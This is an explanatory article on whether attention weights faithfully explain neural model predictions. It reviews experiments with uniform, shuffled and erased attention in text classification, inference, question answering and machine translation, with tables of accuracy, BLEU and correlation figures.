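Mixing can also move evidence to another position instead of spreading it evenly. In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) trained a recurrent classifier with uniform attention on sequences of 40 symbols, where a sequence was positive if it contained the symbol "1". At first, the hidden state at the "1" had by far the highest polarity score in positive sequences. After long training, the last hidden state had the highest score, and the state at the "1" was about average. Attention placed where the evidence is would then highlight the last symbol, whatever it was.

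### Why does training favour useful words at all?

If many classifiers don't need learned attention, it is puzzling that their maps so often highlight words like "waste". The training objective rewards correct labels and never mentions which words deserve attention. Part of the answer is in the derivative of the logit with respect to an attention score:

∂z/∂eᵢ = αᵢ(sᵢ − z)

In a positive text, training raises z, so it raises the attention scores of positions whose polarity score is above the current average and lowers the rest. In a negative text it does the opposite. In both cases, words that favour the correct label gain attention, and neutral words lose it once the model classifies the text correctly. These changes happen even if accuracy would be just as good without them, because a more confident correct answer still reduces the training loss.

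The model first has to learn the polarity scores. Snell and colleagues propose that training has roughly two stages. At first, attention is nearly uniform, and the model learns which words tend to occur with which labels. Attention then moves to the words that already predict the right label. An earlier version, *Understanding Attention Training via Output Relevance* (2020), calls the quantity that drives this shift output relevance. For a two-class model, it amounts to the probability of the correct label if all the attention went to one position, so it rises and falls with the polarity score.

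To test this, Snell and colleagues trained classifiers with attention fixed at uniform and computed the output relevance of every position. They then checked whether the position with the most attention in a normally trained model ranked in the top 5% by relevance in the uniform one. They did the same for the most influential word according to gradients.

| Dataset | Most-attended position in top 5% | Most influential word in top 5% | Expected by chance |
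|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 53% | 62% | 5% |
| AG News | 39% | 43% | 6% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 65% | 65% | 5% |
| SST | 20% | 22% | 8% |

A model that never learned attention can thus partly predict where a normal model will attend. For comparison, Snell and colleagues trained the normal model again with a different random seed. On IMDB, the second run's attention agreed with the first run's at most 53% of the time until the second run's accuracy reached 87%, close to its final 90%. The figures seem to depend on the setup, since the 2020 version reports 18% for IMDB on a very similar measure.

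The 2020 version also reports the reverse experiment, which trained only the attention layer and kept the rest of the classifier frozen at its random starting values, so the model could learn attention but not relevance. On Yelp, the most-attended position in a normal model was among the frozen model's top 5% in 8% of cases, compared with 58% for relevance learned under uniform attention. The gap was smaller on SST (14% compared with 24%). The attention layer therefore doesn't learn much without relevance, even though relevance can develop without attention.

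Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, prove a version of the two stages for a classifier without an encoder. A word's signed frequency is its count in positive texts minus its count in negative texts, divided by the total number of words in the dataset. One gradient step moves each word's vector along the output vector by an amount proportional to the word's signed frequency, apart from a small error. They then train only the query. If every text contains exactly one word that occurs with only one label, and every other word occurs equally often under both labels, the query that training converges to gives each of those single-label words the top weight in its texts. It may also select some irrelevant words unless a further condition holds.

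Real reviews break these assumptions, but Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern on IMDB and Yelp. Words that leaned more strongly toward either label tended to have higher attention scores. This also explains why the map highlighted both "great" and "bad". A word's attention score reflects how strongly it is linked to a label, and its polarity score shows which label that is. The theory is about word counts, so it can't explain how a model handles "not good".

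Training doesn't always produce a sensible attention map, either. When Sun and Lu set λ to 100 on SST, positive words ended up with lower attention scores than neutral ones, yet accuracy was 81.2%, only a point below the result with λ at 10. They trace the low scores to the overlap between the query and θ. Training moves a positive word's vector towards θ to raise its polarity score, which also changes how well the word matches the query. If θ and the query point in partly opposite directions, the word loses attention.

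With three or more possible outputs, the best attention map may give no weight to the most relevant position. In a counterexample by Snell and colleagues, the most relevant position gives the correct answer a probability of 1/3, while two others give it less than 1% each because each strongly favours a different wrong answer. Splitting the attention between those two cancels their errors and raises the probability of the correct answer to 86%.

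The account also made a correct prediction about a task that looks trivial. *Understanding Attention Training via Output Relevance* describes recurrent models that had to copy the numbers 1 to 40 in random order. Every sequence contains the same 40 numbers, so under uniform attention no input number is a better clue to any output number than the others, and attention has no differences in relevance to learn from. Nine of 20 training runs failed. When the numbers were drawn independently, so that some were missing and others repeated, all 20 runs succeeded.

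## Why do inference and question-answering models fail when attention is altered?

Models that read two texts usually do much worse without their learned attention. When Vashishth and colleagues altered attention in natural language inference and question-answering models in the same ways as in text classification models, accuracy fell by 27 to 69 percentage points.

The inference datasets were SNLI, which has 570,000 pairs of English sentences, and MultiNLI, which covers more varied kinds of text. The question-answering datasets were Hermann and colleagues' CNN articles, where the model has to find a missing name, and bAbI, which consists of simple generated stories about people moving between rooms. Answering a bAbI question such as "Where is Sandra?" requires one, two or three facts from the story.

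The two models tested are recurrent. One encodes the two texts separately and uses additive attention. The other is adapted from Rocktäschel and colleagues, and its encoder for the second text starts from the final state of the encoder for the first. The table gives each model's normal accuracy in per cent, followed by the change in percentage points when its attention is altered.

| Model and alteration | SNLI | MultiNLI | CNN | bAbI, one fact | bAbI, two facts | bAbI, three facts |
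|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate encoders, unaltered** | 75.7 | 61.1 | 63.4 | 96.1 | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| Uniform, retrained | −41.8 | −26.6 | −30.8 | −44.4 | −47.4 | −48.4 |
| Uniform, inference-only | −42.9 | −28.7 | −55.9 | −63.4 | −60.4 | −62.1 |
| Random, retrained | −41.6 | −26.7 | −30.9 | −45.0 | −47.3 | −49.9 |
| Random, inference-only | −43.1 | −28.6 | −55.9 | −62.0 | −60.4 | −62.2 |
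| Permuted, inference-only | −41.0 | −27.6 | −54.8 | −67.8 | −68.3 | −66.7 |
| **Linked encoders, unaltered** | 78.1 | 62.4 | 63.6 | 98.6 | 96.2 | 93.2 |
| Uniform, retrained | −44.2 | −27.5 | −30.8 | −47.7 | −47.9 | −49.8 |
| Uniform, inference-only | −45.4 | −30.3 | −43.1 | −67.8 | −62.8 | −60.9 |
| Random, retrained | −44.3 | −27.9 | −30.6 | −47.5 | −48.4 | −49.8 |
| Random, inference-only | −44.9 | −28.3 | −43.3 | −64.9 | −63.3 | −60.9 |
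| Permuted, inference-only | −41.7 | −29.2 | −44.9 | −68.8 | −68.3 | −65.2 |

Vashishth and colleagues report that retraining with uniform attention reduced the accuracy of inference and question-answering models by an average of 49.5% in relative terms, compared with roughly 0.6% for the text classifiers.

Even that figure understates the loss in accuracy, because guessing gets about a third of inference pairs right. On SNLI, the accuracy of the model with separate encoders fell from 75.7% to 33.9%. Always answering "entailment" would score 34.3%, since Jain and Wallace count 3,368 entailments among the 9,824 test pairs. The model therefore lost its entire lead over that baseline, whereas the worst-affected text classifier, the anaemia classifier, lost 24% of its lead. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell from 61.1% to 34.5%, also close to chance.

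### How the hypothesis reaches the classifier

In both inference models, the attention weights apply to the premise, and the hypothesis supplies the query q. The hidden states hᵢ come from the premise alone. According to the published equations, the classifier receives only the context vector c, so the hypothesis can influence the answer only by changing the weights. With uniform attention over T premise words, the context vector becomes

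c = (1/T) Σᵢ hᵢ

and q has no effect on it. The model then has to give the same answer to every hypothesis about a given premise.

In an invented example, the premise is "The man sleeps." With an attention weight of 1, the hidden state at "man" would add 4 to the score for entailment, the one at "sleeps" 4 to the score for contradiction, and the one at the full stop 4 to the score for neutral. For the hypothesis "Someone is asleep", the model gives "man" a weight of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The scores are then 3.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which softmax turns into an 89% probability of entailment. For "The man is running", "sleeps" gets the weight of 0.8 instead, and the model predicts contradiction with the same probability. If the weights are made uniform, each label gets a probability of one third, whatever the hypothesis is.

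A real premise would rarely produce such an exact tie, but its fixed answer would hardly be more accurate than a guess. For each premise, SNLI's annotators wrote one hypothesis per label, and MultiNLI's followed the same procedure. The premise therefore gives almost no clue to the label, and accuracy should fall to about a third.

This explanation comes from reading the equations. Vashishth and colleagues explain the drop differently. They argue that attention over a single text is only a gate, and that this stops being true when there is a second text. The software may not match the paper's equations, but the reported accuracies fit the equations closely.

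The most informative case is the model with linked encoders, whose accuracy on SNLI fell to 33.9% as well. In Rocktäschel and colleagues' original design, the classifier also receives the encoder's final state after it has read both sentences. The retrained model could have used that state to compare the sentences without attention, so Vashishth and colleagues very probably left this connection out.

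Retraining also made little difference on SNLI, because training cannot make up for a missing hypothesis. The model with separate encoders lost 41.8 points when attention was uniform during training and 42.9 when it was made uniform only afterwards. On IMDB, by contrast, retraining had recovered most of the loss.

### What happens without the question?

Retraining did help on CNN, where it raised accuracy with separate encoders from 7.5% to 32.6%. This is probably because an article gives some clue to the answer even without the question, since questions tend to ask about the people and places the article mentions most.

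Hermann and colleagues measured how far such clues go. They also built a model with uniform attention, but their output layer receives the question directly as well as through the weights:

g = tanh(W_r c + W_u u)

Here u is the encoding of the question and c is the context vector from the article. The table compares their results on the CNN test set with those of Vashishth and colleagues' separate encoders.

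| Method | Does the question reach the output? | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention, Vashishth and colleagues | No, according to the equations | 32.6 |
| Most frequent name in the article | No | 33.2 |
| Most frequent name that is not in the question | Yes | 39.3 |
| Uniform attention, Hermann and colleagues | Yes | 39.4 |
| Hand-built word-matching rule | Yes | 50.9 |
| LSTM without attention | Yes | 57.0 |
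| Learned attention, Hermann and colleagues | Yes | 63.0 |
| Learned attention, Vashishth and colleagues | Yes | 63.4 |

Each uniform model does about as well as a simple frequency rule with access to the same texts. Equal scores don't prove that the models learned those rules, but a gap of nearly seven points is about what one would expect if only one of the models could use the question. (Vashishth and colleagues' text actually describes attention over the question, not the article. That is presumably a slip, because the dataset replaces names with arbitrary markers, and a model that saw only the question would have very little to go on.)

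Hermann and colleagues' uniform model had the question and still scored 23.6 points less than their model with learned attention, so a missing question doesn't explain everything. The uniform model's encoder reads the article without knowing the question, and then the model averages the hidden states of about 700 words that mention some 25 different names. Most of the detail needed to answer the question is lost in that average, before the model uses the question at the output layer. Learned attention uses the question earlier, to determine which hidden states go into the average.

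The bAbI models retained more accuracy, scoring between 43% and 52% after retraining with uniform attention. Much of this probably comes from guessing based on the story alone. If a story puts two people in two different rooms, a model that has no information about which person the question concerns can still be right half the time.

### Do these tasks require attention?

Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention is a crucial component of models for these tasks. That is true of their models, but models without any attention layer suggest that the tasks themselves don't require it.

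Hermann and colleagues' LSTM without attention processed the question and then the article as one long sequence. It answered 57.0% of the CNN questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for the model with learned attention and 39.4% for the one with uniform attention. On the *Daily Mail* questions, the scores were 62.2%, 69.0% and 34.4%, in the same order. Because the LSTM processes the question first, it can keep track of relevant details in the article. Making the weights uniform in a model built around attention therefore greatly exaggerates how much the task depends on attention.

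The gap is even smaller for inference. In 2015, Rocktäschel and colleagues reported 80.9% accuracy on SNLI for a pair of LSTMs without attention, where the second started from the first one's memory of the premise. Adding attention raised this to 82.3%. Even without attention, their model was more accurate than both normal models in Vashishth and colleagues' study (75.7% and 78.1%). These figures show that a recurrent model can do inference on SNLI without attention, but they don't show which design is better, because the training set-ups differ.

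A model can label many of the pairs correctly without comparing the two sentences. By 2018, researchers had found that a simple classifier using only single words and pairs of adjacent words from the hypothesis could correctly label about two thirds of SNLI and more than half of MultiNLI. The hypotheses contain accidental clues to their labels. For example, people often used negations when they had to write a contradiction.

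With uniform attention, Vashishth and colleagues' model scored about half as high on SNLI as that classifier, which saw only the hypothesis. If the hypothesis could have reached the output without going through attention, the model should have learned at least some of these clues during retraining. The fall to 33.9% is therefore good evidence that the hypothesis reached the output only through attention, but poor evidence about how much inference depends on attention.

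Whether a model needs attention depends partly on its architecture. For example, connecting the hypothesis directly to the classifier would make the attention weights less necessary without changing the difficulty of the inference task. This matters for the argument that researchers should judge attention as an explanation only in models that need it.

The encoder can be just as necessary as attention. Mohankumar and colleagues compared ordinary LSTMs with models that process each word separately but still use learned attention. On the bAbI task with one fact, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 42.0%, and on CNN from 63.1% to 37.4%. Without an encoder, attention can still select "garden" in "Sandra went to the garden", but the vector for "garden" contains no information about who went there. On SNLI, by contrast, accuracy fell only from 78.2% to 75.4%. A model's need for a component, whether the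 encoder or attention, doesn't make that component's hidden states or weights easy to interpret.

### Erasing one weight

Uniform attention removes the second text from these models, so it can't show whether the positions with the most attention matter more than others. Vashishth and colleagues therefore repeated Serrano and Smith's single-weight test across tasks.

In text classification, erasing the item with the largest attention weight changed the prediction little more than erasing a random item, even when its weight was much larger. In inference and question answering, it changed the prediction substantially more. Shuffling the weights produced a fairly small median change in the classifiers' output, even for inputs whose largest weight was above 0.75, but changed the other models' predictions much more.

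This is better evidence for attention maps than the loss of accuracy under uniform weights, because it compares the top item with a random item from the same input. The top item does tend to matter more to these predictions. However, the difference between tasks may depend less on the number of texts than on how often the text repeats its evidence.

Suppose a story reads "Sandra went to the garden. Daniel went to the kitchen", and the question is where Sandra is. The model gives "garden" a weight of 0.9, "kitchen" 0.06 and the remaining words 0.04. Each room's hidden state has a value of 10 for its own answer and 0 for the other. The weighted scores are therefore 9 for the garden and 0.6 for the kitchen, which gives the correct answer a probability of over 99.9%. Erasing "garden" and rescaling raises the weight on "kitchen" to 0.6. The scores become 0 for the garden and 6 for the kitchen,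 and the probability of the correct answer falls to about 0.2%. Erasing the top sentence hardly mattered in the earlier football example because the other sentence supported the same label, but here the only competing evidence supports a different answer.

Mohankumar and colleagues erased hidden states in order of attention and found that ordinary LSTMs changed their decisions quickly in question answering but much later on several other datasets. They found that the question-answering models tend to attend to the answer words in the passage and can no longer give the answer without them.

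In paraphrase detection, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, decisions took longer to change. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has to consider the whole sentence. Paraphrase detection is a pair-sequence task too, and its model has the same kind of attention layer, so having a second text doesn't guarantee that a few highly weighted words determine the prediction. In the positive diabetes cases, a few such words did determine the prediction, even though the model read only one text.

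Differences in hidden-state similarity can't explain much of the contrast. Conicity, Mohankumar and colleagues' measure of this similarity, was 0.56 for SNLI and 0.53 for Yelp. Yet when Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights, SNLI accuracy fell almost to chance, while Yelp accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points.

### Does attention rank the words correctly?

A model can depend completely on its attention weights even though they are a poor guide to which words matter. In the example of the sleeping man, the model would put most of the weight on the full stop when given a neutral hypothesis such as "The man is dreaming of Paris". Without the learned weights, it would perform no better than chance. But a heatmap that highlights the full stop doesn't explain why the premise doesn't settle what the man is dreaming about.

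The example is artificial, but the attention weights in these inference models do both select parts of the premise and convey everything the classifier learns about the hypothesis. If the hypothesis contains "nobody" and the model has learned that this word usually means contradiction, it can use the clue only by moving attention to premise words whose hidden states favour contradiction. The attention map would then highlight those words, even though "nobody" decided the answer. It can't highlight "nobody" because it covers only the premise.

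Question-answering maps are also limited because they can largely repeat the answer, as when a model attends mainly to "garden" and answers "garden". The words "Sandra went to" establish that the answer is right, but they need very little attention of their own because the hidden state at "garden" can carry their information to the classifier. If Daniel also went to the garden, a model that confused the two people could produce the same answer and a very similar map.

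Based on the single-weight test, Vashishth and colleagues say that attention weights correlate with measures of word importance when the weights depend on two texts. Jain and Wallace's correlations on the same kinds of task give this claim little support. The table shows their average Kendall's τ and Pearson's r from Mohankumar and colleagues. For SNLI, τ is a range over the three labels.

| Dataset | Attention and gradients, recurrent encoder (τ) | Attention and gradients, separate words (τ) | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent encoder (τ) | Attention and gradients, recurrent encoder (r) |
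|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.44 | 0.58 |
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| bAbI, one fact | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| bAbI, two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, three facts | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

With a recurrent encoder, attention and gradients put about 70% of word pairs in the same order on SNLI, but only 60% on CNN and between 58% and 65% on bAbI. The SNLI figures are close to those for most of the text classifiers, and the question-answering figures are lower than most. If attention ranked words better wherever a model depended on it, agreement should be higher on inference and question answering than on text classification.

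The low τ for CNN is probably misleading. An article has around 760 words, most of them irrelevant to the question, so τ mainly reflects how the irrelevant words are ranked. Pearson's r, which is less sensitive to them, is 0.58. This moderate correlation is no better than those for text classification, which range from 0.43 to 0.80 in Mohankumar and colleagues' results.

The results on the harder bAbI tasks look bad on both measures, but the models did these tasks poorly. Mohankumar and colleagues' LSTMs answered only 40% of the two-fact questions and 48% of the three-fact questions correctly, and Jain and Wallace's answered 48% and 62%. Vashishth and colleagues report over 92% on both with similar models, so they may have prepared the stories differently. Weak correlations in a model that gets half its answers wrong don't show how attention behaves in one that has learned the task. High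 correlations prove little here either. On the two-fact questions, the separate-words encoder has the highest τ in the table, 0.84, but Mohankumar and colleagues' version answered only 33% correctly.

On SNLI, attention and gradients may disagree partly because Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed when they compute gradients. In a model where the hypothesis acts only through those weights, every hypothesis word would have a gradient of zero, even though changing the hypothesis can reverse the answer. For premise words, the gradients leave out any effect the words have by attracting attention. Leave-one-out scores include that effect, and SNLI is the only dataset where Jain and Wallace found that these scores did not agree better with gradients than with attention. The τ of about 0.4 between attention and gradients is therefore weak evidence against the attention ranking on SNLI.

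Paraphrase detection is a worse case, with an average r of 0.19 between attention and gradients and −0.06 between attention and Integrated Gradients. The model also put 23.0% of its attention on punctuation, which makes up 11.6% of the text.

The encoder seems to matter more than the number of texts. When Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to keep their hidden states distinct, r rose from 0.56 to 0.91 on bAbI with one fact, from 0.16 to 0.70 with two facts, and from 0.19 to 0.58 in paraphrase detection. Accuracy on these three tasks changed by less than a point. On CNN, r rose from 0.58 to 0.75, but accuracy dropped from 63.1% to 58.2%. On SNLI, however, r fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.51.

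## How much does machine translation depend on attention?

A text classifier makes one decision per text, while a translation model makes one for every word it writes, each requiring a different part of the source sentence. To translate "Der Hund schläft" as "The dog sleeps", the decoder needs "Hund" at the second step and "schläft" at the third. Learned attention can supply them in turn because the query changes as the decoder writes. With uniform attention, the context vector is the same average of the source hidden states at every step, so the decoder has to use what it has already written to determine which part of that average to use next.

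Vashishth and colleagues tested recurrent models on two English-German datasets, Multi30k (image descriptions) and News Commentary. The models used either additive attention or a simpler form that takes the dot product of each hidden state with the decoder's state. They scored the translations with BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 100 and measures how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation. The table shows the scores.

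| Attention | Multi30k, additive | Multi30k, dot-product | News Commentary, additive | News Commentary, dot-product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 31.3 | 31.5 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| Uniform, retrained | 20.9 | 20.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Random, retrained | 21.2 | 21.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Uniform, inference-only | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Random, inference-only | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Permuted, inference-only | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

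Retraining with uniform attention lowers BLEU by an average of 51.2% in relative terms, about the same as the 49.5% drop for inference and question answering, but the cause is different. The inference classifiers apparently had no access to the hypothesis, whereas a retrained translation model can still use the source sentence, which reaches the decoder through the average.

The inference-only scores are close to zero, so the normally trained models depend almost completely on their attention weights. Some of that dependence was avoidable. With additive attention, retraining recovers 19.0 of the 29.4 points lost to uniform weights on Multi30k, but only 3.1 of 11.8 on News Commentary. Uniform weights reduce the hidden states to their average, which is a fixed-length summary. Multi30k's image descriptions are short and simple, which probably explains why the decoder can manage with a summary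 there.

Shuffling does slightly more damage than flattening, probably because it leaves a peak that directs the decoder to the wrong word.

As in question answering, the losses in the table exaggerate how much the task requires attention. When attention was new, *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) reported a gain of 5.0 BLEU points over English-German systems without attention. That large gain is still smaller than the losses from retraining with uniform weights, though the comparison is rough because the datasets differ.

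### Changing one step at a time

Altering attention throughout a translation also lets errors accumulate, because the decoder predicts each word partly from the words it has already produced. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, avoided this by first having their German-English LSTM translate the test sentences normally. They then changed the attention weights at one step at a time, leaving later steps as they were, and checked whether the model still chose the same word.

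The translations contained 139,465 tokens. About 68% were function words, such as "the" and "is", and 32% were content words, such as "world". Punctuation and the end-of-sentence token, which the model produces at the end of a translation, were counted as function words. The table gives the percentage of each type that stayed the same.

| Attention at the altered step | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
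|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, with a new top position | 33 | 6 |
| Uniform | 53 | 11 |
| Top weight erased | 52 | 15 |
| Unchanged under at least one of these three | 68 | 21 |
| All weights set to zero | 9 | 0 |
| All weight on the encoder's last state | 20 | 2 |
| All weight on the top position | 71 | 83 |
| Top weight kept, the rest spread evenly | 86 | 86 |

Across both types, about 40% of tokens remain unchanged under uniform attention. This is compatible with BLEU scores below 2 because BLEU usually counts sequences of up to four words. If each word independently had a 40% chance of remaining unchanged, only 2.6% of four-word sequences would stay intact, even before errors accumulated.

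Moradi and colleagues reason, as Jain and Wallace did for classifiers, that a decision shouldn't have two contradictory justifications. In one of their examples, the model attended mostly to "verfügbar" when translating it as "accessible". When they moved the attention to the preceding word, "alle" ("everyone"), the model still wrote "accessible". They conclude that attention alone can't reliably explain a translation model's decisions.

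The example has the same weakness as the adversarial map that moved weight from "waste" to "was". The encoder reads in both directions, so the hidden state at "alle" may contain information about "verfügbar". The decoder had also generated most of the sentence by then, which narrowed the options for the next word.

### Why function words survive

Moradi and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that the decoder predicts function words largely from the words it has already written, while content words depend more on the source sentence. The tokens that were often preserved fit this explanation. In 96% of cases, "'t" stayed the same under at least one of the three contradictory maps, and this token almost always follows words like "don" and "can". The figures for "be" and "of" were 91% and 87%.

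The end-of-sentence token was unchanged in 94% of cases. Moradi and colleagues cite earlier research that found hidden units in translation models that track output length, and suggest that these units trigger the token. An attention map is therefore a poor way to find out why a model stopped too early and left part of the source untranslated.

Based on the published counts, excluding commas, full stops and the end-of-sentence token lowers the share of unchanged function words from 68% to about 64%, so these tokens alone don't explain why the share is high.

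Function words still need some information from the source. When all the attention weights were zero, only 9% of them stayed the same, and all of those were commas. Moradi and colleagues infer that the decoder is very good at predicting commas by itself, but it may instead have written a comma at every step. Nine per cent of the function words is about 8,500 tokens, and the translations contained 8,582 commas, so nearly every comma stayed the same, while "'t" and "of" never did. A decoder that wrote only commas would produce this result. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the decoder normally chooses words.

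### Do content words support the verdict?

For content words, the results mostly favour attention. Erasing the top weight changed 85% of them, and putting all the weight on the top position left 83% unchanged. For most content words, then, the hidden state with the most attention was nearly enough to produce the word, and the others could rarely replace it. By contrast, erasing the top sentence rarely changed the decisions of Serrano and Smith's classifiers. (A classifier has far fewer outputs to switch to than a translation model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, so the two tests aren't equally demanding.)

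The 21% figure is approximate. Moradi and colleagues tried only three kinds of contradictory map, and a wider search would find more words that can stay the same. Some of the other 79% may also have changed only because the altered context vector was unfamiliar to the decoder.

Many of the content words that survive also come from stock phrases. "Bit" survived in 88% of cases, "course" in 87% and "fact" in 78%, and the decoder could often predict them from the earlier words in "a little bit", "of course" and "in fact". "World" survived in 67% of its 323 occurrences, which is harder to explain this way.

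The verdict is fair for a translation as a whole, because about 53% of all tokens stayed the same under at least one contradictory attention map, but it is too harsh for content words. This model's attention is usually a reasonable guide to which source position produced a particular noun or number.

### Training the decoder to use its attention

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021) took a milder position in a follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*. They wrote that attention is useful and "faithful to some extent", and tried to make it more faithful. They defined a model's faithfulness as the share of output words that change under all three contradictory maps.

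Counting changed words doesn't give a training signal, so they penalised the probability that the model assigns to its original word ŷ when its attention is altered. The loss is

L = −ln p(y) + 0.5 ln p(ŷ | top weight erased) + 0.375 ln p(ŷ | uniform) + 0.125 ln p(ŷ | shuffled)

where y is the correct translation. The first term rewards accurate translation under normal attention, and the others push the original word's probability down under altered attention. Training with this loss from the start went badly, so they first trained the model normally and then switched. They also capped the penalty terms, because a logarithm can fall without limit as the probability approaches zero.

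| Language pair and training | Content words, faithfulness (%) | Function words, faithfulness (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-English, normal | 76 | 32 | 24.85 |
| German-English, with penalty | 89 | 86 | 25.21 |
| Czech-English, normal | 78 | 33 | 19.68 |
| Czech-English, with penalty | 89 | 82 | 20.40 |

The BLEU scores are averages over three separately trained models. Moradi and colleagues suggest that the penalty stops the decoder from relying too heavily on its own guesses. In one example, the normal model translated "im Norden" ("in the north") as "from north america", and the model with the penalty translated it as "from north".

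Training against one alteration also helped with others, which is some evidence that the model didn't simply learn to pass its own test. Training only against shuffled maps raised the share of German-English function words that changed under uniform attention from 48% to 97%. A more serious problem is that any change in the output improves the score, whether or not the weights rank the source words correctly. For function words, the penalty also changes how the model works. If the decoder could properly predict "of" from the previous words, making it depend on the source creates a different model without better explaining the original.

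More concentrated attention was not more faithful. An alternative penalty reduced the normalised entropy of the German-English attention weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, from 0.29 to 0.14, but faithfulness for content words stayed at 76%. The model trained for faithfulness had an entropy of 0.32, so its attention was slightly less concentrated than the normal model's.

### Attention as word alignment

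People often read a translation heatmap as a word alignment, which links each word of the translation to the source words it translates. Bahdanau and colleagues encouraged this reading by describing their model as learning to align. But their own examples contain odd links. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) notes an example where the English source word "said" matches its French translation "a dit" as expected, but the full stop gets almost as much weight as "dit".

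By 2017, researchers had begun to doubt that attention in translation models matches word alignment. Koehn and Knowles wrote that attention may "dramatically diverge" from alignment, as quoted in the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019). *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) examines whether these divergences are mistakes or help the model. A translator may need the subject as well as the verb to choose a verb form, so an attention map that highlights both isn't necessarily wrong.

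In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) separated these possibilities in a German-English transformer. They averaged the weights over the heads in a layer and linked each English word to the source token that received the most attention. They compared these links with human alignments of 508 sentence pairs. The table gives alignment error rates, where 0 means perfect agreement. The last row gives the rate for a statistical program designed for alignment.

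| Method | Linked to the word about to be written | Linked to the word just written |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Attention, final tokens masked | 39.3 | 23.5 |
| Masked, with influential heads counted more | 38.5 | 22.1 |
| GIZA++ | 21.0 | 21.0 |

The attention weights match the decoder's latest input word much better than the word it is about to predict. The match with the input word is best in early layers, and the match with the next word is best in late layers. A heatmap with rows labelled by the next word can therefore look misaligned partly because some of the attention relates to the input word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà still analysed the next word, because predicting it is the decision an explanation should address.

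About 61% of the errors in that setting came from words that attended to the final full stop or the end-of-sentence token. Neither token has much to do with the meaning of the word, but there is a good reason to attend to them. In a transformer, a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, which it computes from the encoder's hidden states. The value vector of the end-of-sentence token had a length of almost zero. (In one of five training runs, the full stop took over this role.) The decoder then adds the result to its own state:

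new state = old state + Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

If an attention head puts 0.95 of its weight on a token whose vector is close to zero, the weighted sum contains very little from the source, and the next word depends mostly on information already in the decoder. The model can therefore use such tokens to reduce the source's contribution.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà added small amounts of noise to either the source or the words already written and measured how much the predicted probability varied. In their main example, "gentlemen" depended mostly on the preceding "ladies and", and its attention went largely to the final tokens. That attention is wrong as an alignment but correctly reflects where the prediction came from, which shows why human alignments can't measure faithfulness.

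Their title also states that the weights "largely explain model predictions", which is stronger than the evidence supports. They compare attention with measured contributions in detail for only one sentence. Over the whole test set, they report that 49.1% of prepositions and similar words give more than half of their attention to the final tokens, compared with 33.9% of particles and 6.8% of numbers. This agrees with the normal German-English model in the follow-up by Moradi and colleagues, where 84% of numbers changed under every contradictory map but only 13% of particles did. Determiners fit this pattern less well. Only 9.4% of them attend mostly to the final tokens, even though 65% stayed unchanged under at least one contradictory map in the recurrent model.

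### Recent evidence

Empty-looking attention is even more common in newer translation models. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, examined NLLB-200, Meta's model for 200 languages. When it translated English into four African languages, the end-of-sentence token and other special tokens took 78% to 87% of the cross-attention, and ordinary words only 9% to 17%. For German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, ordinary words got 17% to 20%. (Elsewhere the paper puts their share at 30% to 35%, so the exact level is uncertain.)

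Mutisya and Mugane recommend removing special tokens, language tags and punctuation, then rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1. This makes sense for studying alignment, and they found a clear diagonal pattern after doing it. But it can remove important information when the goal is to explain a prediction. If 0.95 of the attention weight is on the final token and 0.05 is on "Kollegen" when the decoder produces "gentlemen", removing the final token and rescaling gives "Kollegen" a weight of 1, although the decoder took almost nothing from the source.

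Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) tested whether importance maps contain information that a second model can use. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, they computed eight kinds of map from trained translation models and fed them into the attention layers of new ones. Attention maps from Marian-MT, a small translation model, were among the three most helpful kinds, and the best maps raised BLEU by 20 to 29 points, depending on the language pair. Maps from the larger mBART model helped less consistently. For German-English, its attention maps lowered BLEU with three of the four methods of adding them.

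The gains look so large because the maps came from the reference translation and therefore leaked information about the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues use the scores only to rank the methods. The ranking may favour attention for a reason unrelated to faithfulness, since they found that another transformer could reproduce attention maps more easily than any other kind. A map can help because it aligns words well, even if the original model's predictions depended on something else.

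In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) compared cross-attention with importance scores from other methods in models that transcribe or translate speech. Cross-attention captured about half of the input relevance that those scores measured, and averaging over heads and layers improved the match. Errors in the other scores may account for some of the remaining gap.

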